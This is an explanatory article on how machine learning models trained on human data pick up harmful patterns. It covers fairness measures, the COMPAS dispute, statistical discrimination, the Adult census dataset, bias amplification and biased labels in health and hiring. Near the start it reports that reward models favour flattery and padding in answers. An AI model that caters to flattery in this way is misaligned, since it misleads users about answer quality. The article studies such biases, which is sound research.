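# Distinguishing harmful from useful patterns in machine learning models trained on human data

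## What a learned pattern is and how unequal treatment is measured

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. In machine learning, a developer collects past cases, each with a recorded answer called a label, and a training procedure searches for a sorting rule that reproduces the labels as closely as possible. When the cases are people and the labels come from human decisions or ratings, the rule can reproduce old inequalities along with the useful information. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how to detect, measure and address this.

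### How a model picks up a pattern

In the lending example, each past borrower supplies an input X (income, debts, years in the job, postcode) and a label Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A simple classifier, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The weights start out arbitrary. The training procedure computes the total error of the scores against the labels (the loss), shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times until the weights settle. The lender then picks a threshold to turn the score into a yes-or-no prediction, Ŷ. If wrongly predicting repayment and wrongly predicting default are equally bad, no rule makes fewer errors than predicting 1 whenever P(Y = 1 | X = x) is above one half, as the chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and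 Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* explains.

This procedure does not depend on why an input helps. If borrowers from one postcode defaulted more often, and the other inputs do not already account for the difference, the postcode gets a weight, whether the cause was a factory closure or a bank's habit of offering worse terms there. A pattern is a relation between inputs and labels that a model has come to use in this way. Many papers call it a correlation. Statisticians use "spurious correlation" for a relation that is not causal, while machine learning researchers often use it for any relation they think a model should not use.

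Larger models work the same way but have many more weights, arranged in layers. The numbers a middle layer computes from an input are the model's representation of that input, usually written Z.

Language models learn from text in the same way, except that the text supplies its own labels. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the weights to make the one that came next more likely. In a second stage, developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*). Here too, training keeps whatever helps to predict people's preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models and similar preference models with human raters on answers that differed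 in surface features such as flattery and padding. These features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with the raters' preferences. Reward models can also learn social stereotypes, and Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that they can systematically reward harmful ones. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence on race and religion and the stereotypical one on gender and profession. When averaged, the two tendencies nearly cancelled out, so the models looked neutral.

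### The goal, and the two tests inside it

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) describe the aim of the field. Ideally, they write, a model would capture exactly those generalizations that are useful for its task and that do not discriminate "in a way which the people building those models consider unfair".

That sentence contains two tests. The first is statistical. A pattern is useful if the model makes more mistakes on new cases without it. The second test, whether the pattern is unfair, is a moral one that no amount of data can settle. The textbook's *Introduction* gives an example of a pattern that passes the first test but not the second. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, so age is useful for predicting reoffending, yet judges are reluctant to lengthen a sentence because a defendant is young, since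 they regard the young as less culpable. The sentence from Zhang and colleagues also leaves the moral test to the people who build the model, who are seldom the people it classifies.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute, written A, is a group membership on which decisions should not wrongly depend. United States law recognises race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth, among others. (Zhang and colleagues use the letter Z for it, which can confuse a reader who has met Z as the representation.)

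Deleting the protected attribute A from the data usually fails to prevent unequal treatment because other inputs, called proxies, reveal it. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, cite the American zip code as a proxy for race. Weak proxies can also reveal A when combined. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A browsing history contains hundreds of similarly weak signals, which together can identify gender quite accurately. A model trained without A can use these signals to learn nearly the same rule. Le Quy and colleagues warn that deleting every input that correlates with A might drastically reduce the usefulness of the data.

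A language model's input has no race field that could be removed, but the text itself can carry a dialect associated with race. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave nine models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American English, then trained a simple classifier to guess the dialect from each model's representation at the point of answering. The classifier was right at least 99 per cent of the time for every model. This shows that the representations contain information about dialect, but it does not establish that the models' answers depend on it, though the paper also reports weaker reasoning on the African American English versions.

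### Measuring unequal treatment

Suppose the lender's model has scored 200 past applicants, 100 from each of two groups. The numbers are invented.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model predicted repayment | 40 | 16 |
| Repaid, model predicted default | 10 | 4 |
| Defaulted, model predicted repayment | 10 | 16 |
| Defaulted, model predicted default | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

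The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose label is positive, P(Y = 1 | A = a). It is calculated from the records alone and does not depend on a model. The base rate is 50 per cent in group 0 (40 + 10 out of 100) and 20 per cent in group 1 (16 + 4 out of 100).

**Demographic parity** means that the model gives positive predictions at the same rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

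The lender's model predicts repayment for 50 people in group 0 and for 32 in group 1, so it fails demographic parity by 18 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to this measure. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same number in each. Second, when base rates differ, even a perfect model fails it. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would approve 50 people in group 0 and 20 in group 1, a gap of 30 percentage points.

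Their alternative, **equalized odds**, compares like with like. Among people with the same true label, the prediction should not depend on the group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Of the people who repaid, the model approved 40 out of 50 in group 0 and 16 out of 20 in group 1, which is 80 per cent both times. Of those who defaulted, it wrongly approved 10 out of 50 and 16 out of 80, which is 20 per cent both times. Equalized odds therefore holds exactly, and false positive and false negative rates match. A weaker version, equal opportunity, asks only for the first of these equalities. (Readers who go to the preprint by Zhang and colleagues should know that the wording of its Definition 2 has a misprint. It conditions on the prediction Ŷ, where it should condition on the true label Y; the formula underneath is correct.)

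**Calibration** concerns what a score means. Let R be the model's score before the lender applies a threshold. The score is calibrated by group if, among people with score r, a share r turns out positive in each group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and group a

Of the applicants with a score of 0.7, seven in ten should repay, whichever group they belong to. The table records only yes-or-no predictions, so the corresponding check is whether a given prediction is equally reliable in both groups, and it is not. Of the people predicted to repay, 40 out of 50 did so in group 0 (80 per cent) and 16 out of 32 in group 1 (50 per cent). Of those predicted to default, 20 per cent repaid in group 0 and about 6 per cent in group 1. A loan officer who noticed this would have a reason to treat two people with the same prediction differently according to their group.

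The model thus passes one measure and fails the other two because the groups have different base rates. When error rates are the same in both groups, the group with the lower repayment rate is approved less often, and a larger share of its approvals are mistakes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration within groups and a score-based form of equalized odds can both hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the matching result for yes-or-no predictions.

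Chouldechova's proof is a single equation. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of positive predictions that are correct, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then, within any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is not, FPR has to differ. Improving the model does not remove this constraint. Suppose the lender improves its predictions for group 1 until 80 per cent of approvals in that group are correct, as in group 0, while still missing 20 per cent of the group's repayers. The equation gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, against 20 per cent in group 0, so the change improves calibration but violates equalized odds. Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. With the table's error rates, the approval rate is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which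 changes whenever p does.

This arithmetic explains the best-known dispute in the field. American courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, so the "positive" label here is the bad outcome. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found that the data supported both claims. In that data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that far apart, an equally reliable rating had to have unequal error rates. Deciding which inequality is worse requires the moral test, and Chouldechova describes fairness itself as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

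All these measures use only the group, the label and the prediction, so they can reveal a gap but not the pattern that produced it. Hardt and colleagues proved that identical statistics can come from two situations that have quite different causes and that most people would judge differently.

### The Adult dataset

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one table of census records, used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Zhang and colleagues used it to test adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's predictions. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) used it to study how much accuracy a model loses when outcome rates are made equal.

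The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996) covers 48,842 people from 1994 US census data, all over 16 and with some working hours and income. It has 14 attributes for each person, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, marital status, race and sex. About two thirds of the people are men. About 7 per cent of the records have missing values, and many researchers drop them, which leaves 45,222. The "relationship" column includes the values Husband and Wife, so a model that is never given the sex column can still infer the sex of many married people.

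Zhao and Gordon report that 31.0 per cent of the men and 11.3 per cent of the women in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000. A model that predicted every person's income bracket correctly would therefore miss demographic parity by 19.7 percentage points. A program that predicted "below $50,000" for everybody would be right about 75 per cent of the time, so a model with 85 per cent accuracy is only about 10 points better.

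In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that use the Adult dataset and argued that its $50,000 income threshold makes it a poor guide to other problems. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Because nearly all the women and Black people in the data fall below the threshold, a standard model is more accurate on them (92.7 and 91.4 per cent) than on everyone together (85 per cent), the reverse of the usual finding. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other thresholds, reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. The accuracy loss measured on Adult therefore applies to one unusual threshold and is probably low.

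### The order of work

Separating harmful patterns from useful ones starts with checking the labels, because equalized odds and calibration both take Y as the truth, and a model can satisfy either while copying a faulty record. The next step is to find out which patterns the model uses. One common tool is the matched-pair test, in which the tester shows the model two inputs that differ only in cues to group membership and compares the outputs. People can then judge whether a pattern is harmful and, if it is, try to remove it by changing the data, the training or the model. This is usually called debiasing, though Zhang and colleagues concede that the word may not be quite right, since some bias can remain. Removal often reduces accuracy, and part of the loss can be calculated in advance from the base rates. The last step is to check that the model still makes the distinctions its task requires.

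## Why models learn patterns that are both predictive and discriminatory

Group membership can help a model predict an outcome even when it has no influence of its own on that outcome. Zhang and colleagues constructed a small artificial dataset that shows how. They attach no story to the numbers, but in the lending example the recipe could read as follows:

1. Pick a group r, either 0 or 1, with equal chance. This is the protected attribute.
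2. Draw v, the applicant's underlying ability to repay, from a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on r, with variance 1.
3. Draw u, the lender's measurement of that ability, from a bell curve centred on v, again with variance 1.
4. Draw w, the applicant's later finances, from another bell curve centred on v with variance 1. The label y is 1 if w is above zero.

The model receives r and u, never v, and has to predict y.

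In Zhang and colleagues' procedure for generating the data, r affects y only through v, although they describe y as depending directly on both. Two applicants with the same v have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group, so a lender who could see v would not need r to predict repayment.

### Noisy measurements make group membership informative

The lender sees only u, and the error in u is as large as the real spread of ability within each group. That leaves two clues to v. The measurement suggests a value near u, and the group suggests a value near r. Both clues have variance 1, so the best estimate weights them equally: it is (u + r)/2. The remaining uncertainty about v has variance 1/2, and w adds a further 1, which gives

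P(y = 1 | u, r) = Φ((u + r)/√6) ≈ σ(0.7u + 0.7r)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a weighted sum into a score. Zhang and colleagues got the right-hand side when they trained an ordinary logistic regression on the data. The fitted model is therefore close to the best possible predictor from these two inputs, and collecting more cases would not lower the weight on r.

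An applicant with a measurement of u = 0 gets a score of 0.50 in group 0 and 0.67 in group 1. A member of group 0 needs a measurement one unit higher to get the same score as someone in group 1. This applies even to members of group 0 whose true ability is well above their group's average.

Economists call this statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker fills gaps in what is known about a person with the average of that person's group. It requires no hostility towards the group, and it can be the most accurate policy available. Its strength depends on the quality of the measurement. If the error in u has variance s² instead of 1, the best estimate of v becomes (u + s²r)/(1 + s²), so r counts s² times as much as u. A lender who cut the error variance to a quarter would therefore cut the relative weight of group membership to a quarter. If a lender measures one group less precisely,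 perhaps because its members have short credit histories, the best predictor gives more weight to their group and less to their own record.

### Removing the protected attribute leaves its proxies

Zhang and colleagues point out that if the lender deletes r and trains on u alone, u serves as a proxy for r. In the toy data, an applicant with measurement u belongs to group 1 with probability σ((2u − 1)/4), which is 27 per cent at u = −1.5 and 73 per cent at u = 2.5. Without r, the best estimate of v uses the same formula as before, with this probability in place of r.

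The table shows the result if the lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above one half. The percentages follow from the recipe, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who repay | 50% | 76% | 26 |
| Approved by a model that sees u and r | 50% | 92% | 42 |
| Approved by a model that sees only u | 61% | 84% | 23 |

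Deleting r nearly halves the gap in approvals and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, from about 72 to about 71 per cent. A gap of 23 points remains, and the lender cannot remove it by deleting u as well, since u is the only evidence about the individual. A model can close the gap only if it has access to r, which it can use to offset the group difference in u. The version that Zhang and colleagues trained against an adversary does this by putting a negative weight on r.

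Real inputs often resemble u in this respect. A lender can learn something about the local job market from a postcode and, in a segregated city, something about an applicant's race. An employer can learn about a candidate's training from the name of their college, and also the candidate's sex if it is a women's college. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes such proxies in models that estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest. A model trained on rearrest, a label that is itself affected by social bias, learns to predict high risk from traits correlated with being Black.

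### Accurate statistics and stereotypes in the same numbers

A developer can inspect a postcode because it is a separate column, but in models of language the same number can encode both useful and harmful information. The early evidence comes from word vectors (also called word embeddings), a standard way of representing words in the mid-2010s. A program reads a large body of text and gives each word a list of around 300 numbers, so that words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them.

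In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used word vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text to give each of 50 occupations a gender score. To calculate it, they took the average similarity of the occupation's vector to words such as "woman" and "her", subtracted its average similarity to words such as "man" and "his", and divided the result by the spread of those similarities. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the 2015 United States labour statistics. The program was not given those statistics, so the correlation came from patterns in how people write.

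In the same vectors, European American names were also nearer to pleasant words and African American names nearer to unpleasant ones, with an effect size of 1.41 on a measure that cannot exceed 2. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues then tested the names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Candidates with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview offer. In the word vectors, the two groups of names differed in pleasantness by an effect size of 1.50. Pleasantness is only a rough stand-in for an employer's decision, but the difference poses a practical risk. For example, a simple program that rated the mood of a sentence by adding up the pleasantness of its words would rate the same sentence higher with a European American name than with an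 African American one.

*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) found that the occupation scores mix accurate information with prejudice, so the prejudice is not confined to the name scores. In vectors trained on Google News, the real share of women in an occupation accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in its gender association, and occupations with an even split had almost no association either way. But when the researchers added online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation was to the same regression, the ratings predicted the gender association and the real shares no longer did.

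That regression is only a rough guide, because stereotypes partly follow real workforce shares and the two are hard to separate in a short list of occupations. Garg and colleagues also ran a more informative test, which compared how far the raters' judgments and the vectors each departed from what an occupation's workforce would predict. Where the raters considered an occupation more female than its workforce implied, the vectors tended to depart in the same direction (a correlation of 0.65). An occupation's gender score therefore reflects both its actual workforce and popular beliefs about it, so deleting the score removes both kinds of information.

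Word vectors of this kind, now mostly of historical interest, give each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas current language models compute a new representation for every context. Both learn from which words people use together, so both can learn the same mixture of useful and harmful patterns.

### Models can exaggerate a pattern

A common defence of a biased model is that it merely reflects its data. In some cases it goes further than the data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the people and objects taking part in it. In the training photographs of cooking, 33 per cent of the cooks were men. In the model's labels for new photographs, 16 per cent were. (The paper's abstract expresses the same result as a gap between women's and men's shares, which grew from 33 to 68 per cent.)

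A model can label too few cooks as men even when nothing is wrong with its training. Suppose, for illustration, that half the photographs show the cook clearly and the other half show only a pair of hands. In the clear half, a good model labels 33 per cent of the cooks as men. In the unclear half, its best guess is always "woman", which is right two times out of three. Overall, it labels only 16.5 per cent of the cooks as men. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many of their photographs were unclear, but they say that models of this type use correlations between labels where the visual evidence is weak.

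Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the share of the more common gender rose by an average of 5 percentage points, although fewer than half of the activities showed any increase. The average increase was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender made up more than 70 per cent of the people in the training data. For objects in a second collection of photographs, the average was 3.6 points.

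The toy lending data show a similar exaggeration. The gap in repayment is 26 points, but the model that sees u and r approves the two groups at rates 42 points apart. Its scores average 50 per cent in group 0 and 76 per cent in group 1, exactly the true rates, so the excess comes from turning scores into yes-or-no decisions. A person with a 60 per cent chance of repaying and one with a 95 per cent chance both count as a full approval. The model that sees only u has an approval gap of 23 points, slightly smaller than the repayment gap, so exaggeration is not inevitable.

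*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* predicts that most decision-making models that learn from a biased outcome will be more biased than their training data, because they use traits correlated with race as predictors. This mechanism explains how a model inherits bias, but whether the model ends up more biased than the data also depends on the inputs, the base rates and the decision threshold.

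Newer models also exaggerate imbalances in their training data, by amounts that vary with their design. Two 2025 papers examine this in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* trained models on handwritten sixes and nines in unequal proportions. The shallowest model roughly reproduced the proportions, while deeper ones overproduced the more common digit. Adding parameters without adding depth made little difference. Deeper models also widened a 58 to 42 imbalance between female and male faces in a set of photographs. *How I Met Your Bias* changed only the number of steps a trained model used to generate an image. The images were less biased than the training data with few steps and more biased with many, so a developer can change the amount of bias after training.

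*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reviews studies of language models and concludes that biases in the models' output are typically stronger than in the training data or in the people who wrote it, and that many have grown with each new generation of models. However, the leading reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested leaned against stereotypes on race and religion. The review also describes biases with no apparent source in human records. Language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people, and in selection tasks they have come to favor some invented social groups over others even though the candidates were equally good. It is not clear that cleaning the training data would remove either bias.

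### Training favours easy features and large groups

In the cases so far, the model uses its information about as well as possible. But training has tendencies that can lead a model to rely on a group-related pattern even when a better one is available.

One cause is simplicity bias. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the tendency of deep neural networks to favour simpler patterns over more complex ones, even when both are equally predictive. For example, the background of a photograph is easier to learn than the shape of the animal in front of it. The paper also describes networks meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that instead relied on metal tokens in the scans, which differed between hospitals. For a model that judges people, an accent or a style of dress may be easier to learn than the competence it is meant to assess.

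Another tendency comes from averaging. The training loss is an average over all cases, so a group that makes up 3 per cent of the data contributes about 3 per cent of the total, unless its errors are unusually large. Bachoc, Boustany and their co-authors studied the consequences mathematically and in experiments. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, write the loss as a sum

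L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, L₁ is the majority's contribution and L₀ the minority's. They call a model that minimises L₁ alone a stereotypical predictor, because it ignores the minority altogether.

Their simplest example has a single weight x. The majority's loss is x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The minority's loss is ε(x − c)²/2, which is lowest at x = c, where ε is a small number that reflects the size of the minority. The total loss is lowest at x = εc/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, training on both groups moves the weight about 1 per cent of the way from the majority's ideal value to the minority's.

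A large network has enough weights to serve both groups, so the main problem is how long it takes to learn to do so. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, every point where training on all the data can come to rest has a stereotypical predictor close by. Almost everywhere else, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss. Training therefore tends to approach a stereotypical predictor first. The model then has to learn the features that matter to the minority in a region where the loss is nearly flat and each step is tiny. A developer who stops training when the overall accuracy looks good may stop before the model has learned those features.

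The team measured the delay on the Adult census data, where their minority was women earning more than $50,000, who made up 3 per cent of the training set. After the network had reached 90 per cent accuracy overall, it needed a further 416 per cent of that training time to reach 90 per cent on these women, or about five times as long in total. The choice of minority matters because a model could predict a low income for every woman in Adult and be right about nearly nine in ten, but it would be wrong about all the high earners.

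Larger networks shortened the delay but did not eliminate it. The researchers took a collection of small photographs in ten classes and cut one class to 1 per cent of its original size. A network with about half a million parameters needed 450 per cent more training to catch up on that class, and one with 42 million needed 145 per cent more. When the class kept 80 per cent of its photographs, there was no delay. Longer training is not a complete answer, however, since the researchers warn that very large models can pick up spurious correlations.

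A model's preferences for easy features and for large groups can reinforce each other. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) considers software that scores schoolwork by English language learners and other pupils. Most of the high-scoring answers in the training data come from the other pupils, who are the majority, so a model may treat their typical phrasing as a sign of proficiency instead of the content it is meant to score. In the paper's breakdown of errors, this would appear as more undeserved high scores for the majority and more undeserved low scores for the learners.

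The right remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give a hypothetical example. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model rarely recommends women also collects more examples of women, but his model does not improve. His labels are ratings by human assessors, so the new examples repeat the same judgements. More data would not help with the toy lending problem either, because the weight on r is already the best one for prediction. Suresh and Guttag add that even perfectly measured and sampled data can lead to harm if the world they describe is unequal.

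### Why predictive strength cannot sort the patterns

Harmful patterns can be as predictive as useful ones, so a developer cannot always remove them by ranking all the patterns by how much they help and deleting those at the bottom. In the toy data, the model gives the applicant's own measurement and the protected attribute the same weight, 0.7, so no cut-off based on weight can keep the first and remove the second.

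Testing the model on new data does not always help either. Testing at another hospital reveals the problem with the metal tokens in the X-rays, because they stop predicting the disease there. Ye and colleagues have cases like this in mind when they define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, even though it predicts the labels in the training set. In statistical discrimination, however, r will keep predicting repayment in every new sample as long as the two groups differ on average and the measurement remains noisy.

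More elaborate statistics have the same limitation. Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature F reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

I(F; Y) = Σ p(f, y) log [p(f, y) / (p(f) p(y))]

The mutual information between a feature and a label is zero when the two are independent and grows as one becomes more predictive of the other. It is calculated only from probabilities, so it does not reflect why the feature predicts the label or whether anyone would object to using that feature.

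In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) ranked groups of features in three datasets by their mutual information with the label. One dataset consists of film posters and plot summaries, labelled by genre. The other two, CREMA-D and RAVDESS, contain recordings of actors expressing emotions, labelled by emotion. The researchers had tags marking the features in each dataset as "core" (relevant to the task, such as the plot or a facial expression) or "spurious" (such as the look of a poster, the background or demographic cues).

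Several of the 20 most informative groups consisted mainly of unwanted features. For the films, the poster's appearance was more informative about genre than several groups of wanted features. In CREMA-D, surface visual properties were more informative than small facial movements, even though the movements have much more to do with emotion. In RAVDESS, the wanted and unwanted groups were about equally informative. Chung and colleagues also compared how well each kind of feature alone separated the labels. On one measure, the two kinds differed only marginally, and in some cases the unwanted features did at least as well. On another, the wanted features did modestly better in every case.

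These results concern human-made tags, so they describe what information is available but not how a model would use it. Chung and colleagues also measured how strongly a model's predictions responded when they adjusted the parts of the model assigned to wanted and unwanted features. For the films, the response was larger for unwanted features (0.16 against 0.11), while for CREMA-D it was larger for wanted ones (0.14 against 0.11). These models were deliberately given some training on labels derived from unwanted cues, so an ordinary model might behave differently.

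If two features predict the label equally well, something other than predictive strength must determine which one a model uses. Recent experiments on language models have tested this by making two features coincide completely in the training data. In one experiment, every passage in the first class was computer code with Spanish text and every passage in the second was English prose, so a model could separate the classes perfectly by language or by content. When the experimenters then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

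They repeated the contest with 37 features and found that they could rate each one's strength with a single number, as chess players are rated. For pairs left out of the calculation, the difference between the two ratings predicted the winner 92 per cent of the time. Language and eccentric spelling were among the strongest features. The weakest included whether a passage contained a falsehood, gave harmful advice or went along with a user's mistake. Most of the work used a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the ranking largely held in one with 27 billion, where harmful advice was somewhat stronger. The list included no direct marker of race or sex, but the high rating of language suggests that a model may learn to rely on dialect when it happens to coincide with the label in the training data.

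Ratings like these have to be measured for each training method, and they cover only the artificial case in which two features coincide perfectly. Nothing comparable exists for ordinary training data. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the science of training, points out that no current theory lets a developer predict from a dataset which biases a model will acquire, or which changes to the data would prevent them. Developers measure bias after training and try one correction after another.

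Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define bias as any prior information that a system brings to a task, and argue that intelligence is impossible without it. They define prejudice as the part of bias that does harm. Because it is "identifiable only by its negative consequences", they argue, no algorithm can find it from the data alone, even with a complete statistical account. Narayanan concluded in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that developers should have an explicit way of determining which biases are acceptable, instead of trying to clean every bias out of language.

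## Checking whether the labels record what they are meant to

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the labels of cases held back from training. If the labels are systematically wrong, the held-back cases contain the same errors as the training cases and the comparison cannot reveal them, so developers should check the labels first.

### One test score, two meanings

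Suppose a company's raters assess 100 job applicants in each of two groups, and record 60 people in group 0 and 40 in group 1 as good. The records may be right, or each group may contain 60 good applicants and the raters missed 20 of those in group 1. The records would be identical in either case, so they can't show which is true.

One model reproduces the records exactly. Another approves the same 100 people and also the 20 people in group 1 whom the raters missed in world 2.

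| | Score on the records | Truly right in world 1 | Truly right in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reproduces the records | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Model that approves 20 more people | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The developer sees only the first column of figures. In world 2, the model with the higher test score is the worse one. Equalized odds does not help, because the model that copies the records satisfies it perfectly. The other model appears to have a false positive rate of 33 per cent in group 1 (20 of the 60 people recorded as not good) and zero in group 0. The effect of equal approval rates on accuracy also depends on the world. In world 1 they must reduce accuracy, and Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound on the reduction. In world 2 the best model already has equal approval rates.

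Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, produced the same reversal with real applications. They treated the admissions scores of 1,112 applicants to a master's program in public policy, each between 4 and 20, as the truth. They made biased copies of these scores by adding an average of b points for men and subtracting b for women, with b from 0 to 2.5.

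Some of their models used general-purpose text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a document, which in this case revealed gender almost perfectly. Another used only 396 features that admissions officers considered relevant, such as coursework and work experience. The embedding models predicted the biased scores better, but the model limited to relevant features predicted the original scores better. At b = 2.5, the embedding model's top fifth of applicants included almost no women, and that group's average original score had fallen. The researchers injected this bias themselves, and the original scores may also contain errors, so the experiment shows how the reversal happens but doesn't measure how common it is.

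### A substitute for the thing people care about

Developers often want to predict a quantity that no database contains, so they train the model on something close to it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the care program, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

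The researchers had the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with the program's scores, inputs and training label, which outsiders rarely see. The program did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia.

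The cause was the label. The program predicted what a patient's care would cost in the following year, and was about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Even a program that predicted costs perfectly would therefore have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

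To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
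| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and each of the three models predicted the others' outcomes reasonably well. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

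Human review had corrected much less. Of the patients who joined the care program, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from each score band. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same bands would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent.

### A record of past human judgement

Hiring models often learn from earlier hiring decisions or assessors' ratings. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described a well-known example, based on accounts from five people familiar with it. From 2014, an Amazon team built programs that rated applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of résumés, mostly from men.

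By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to these terms, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

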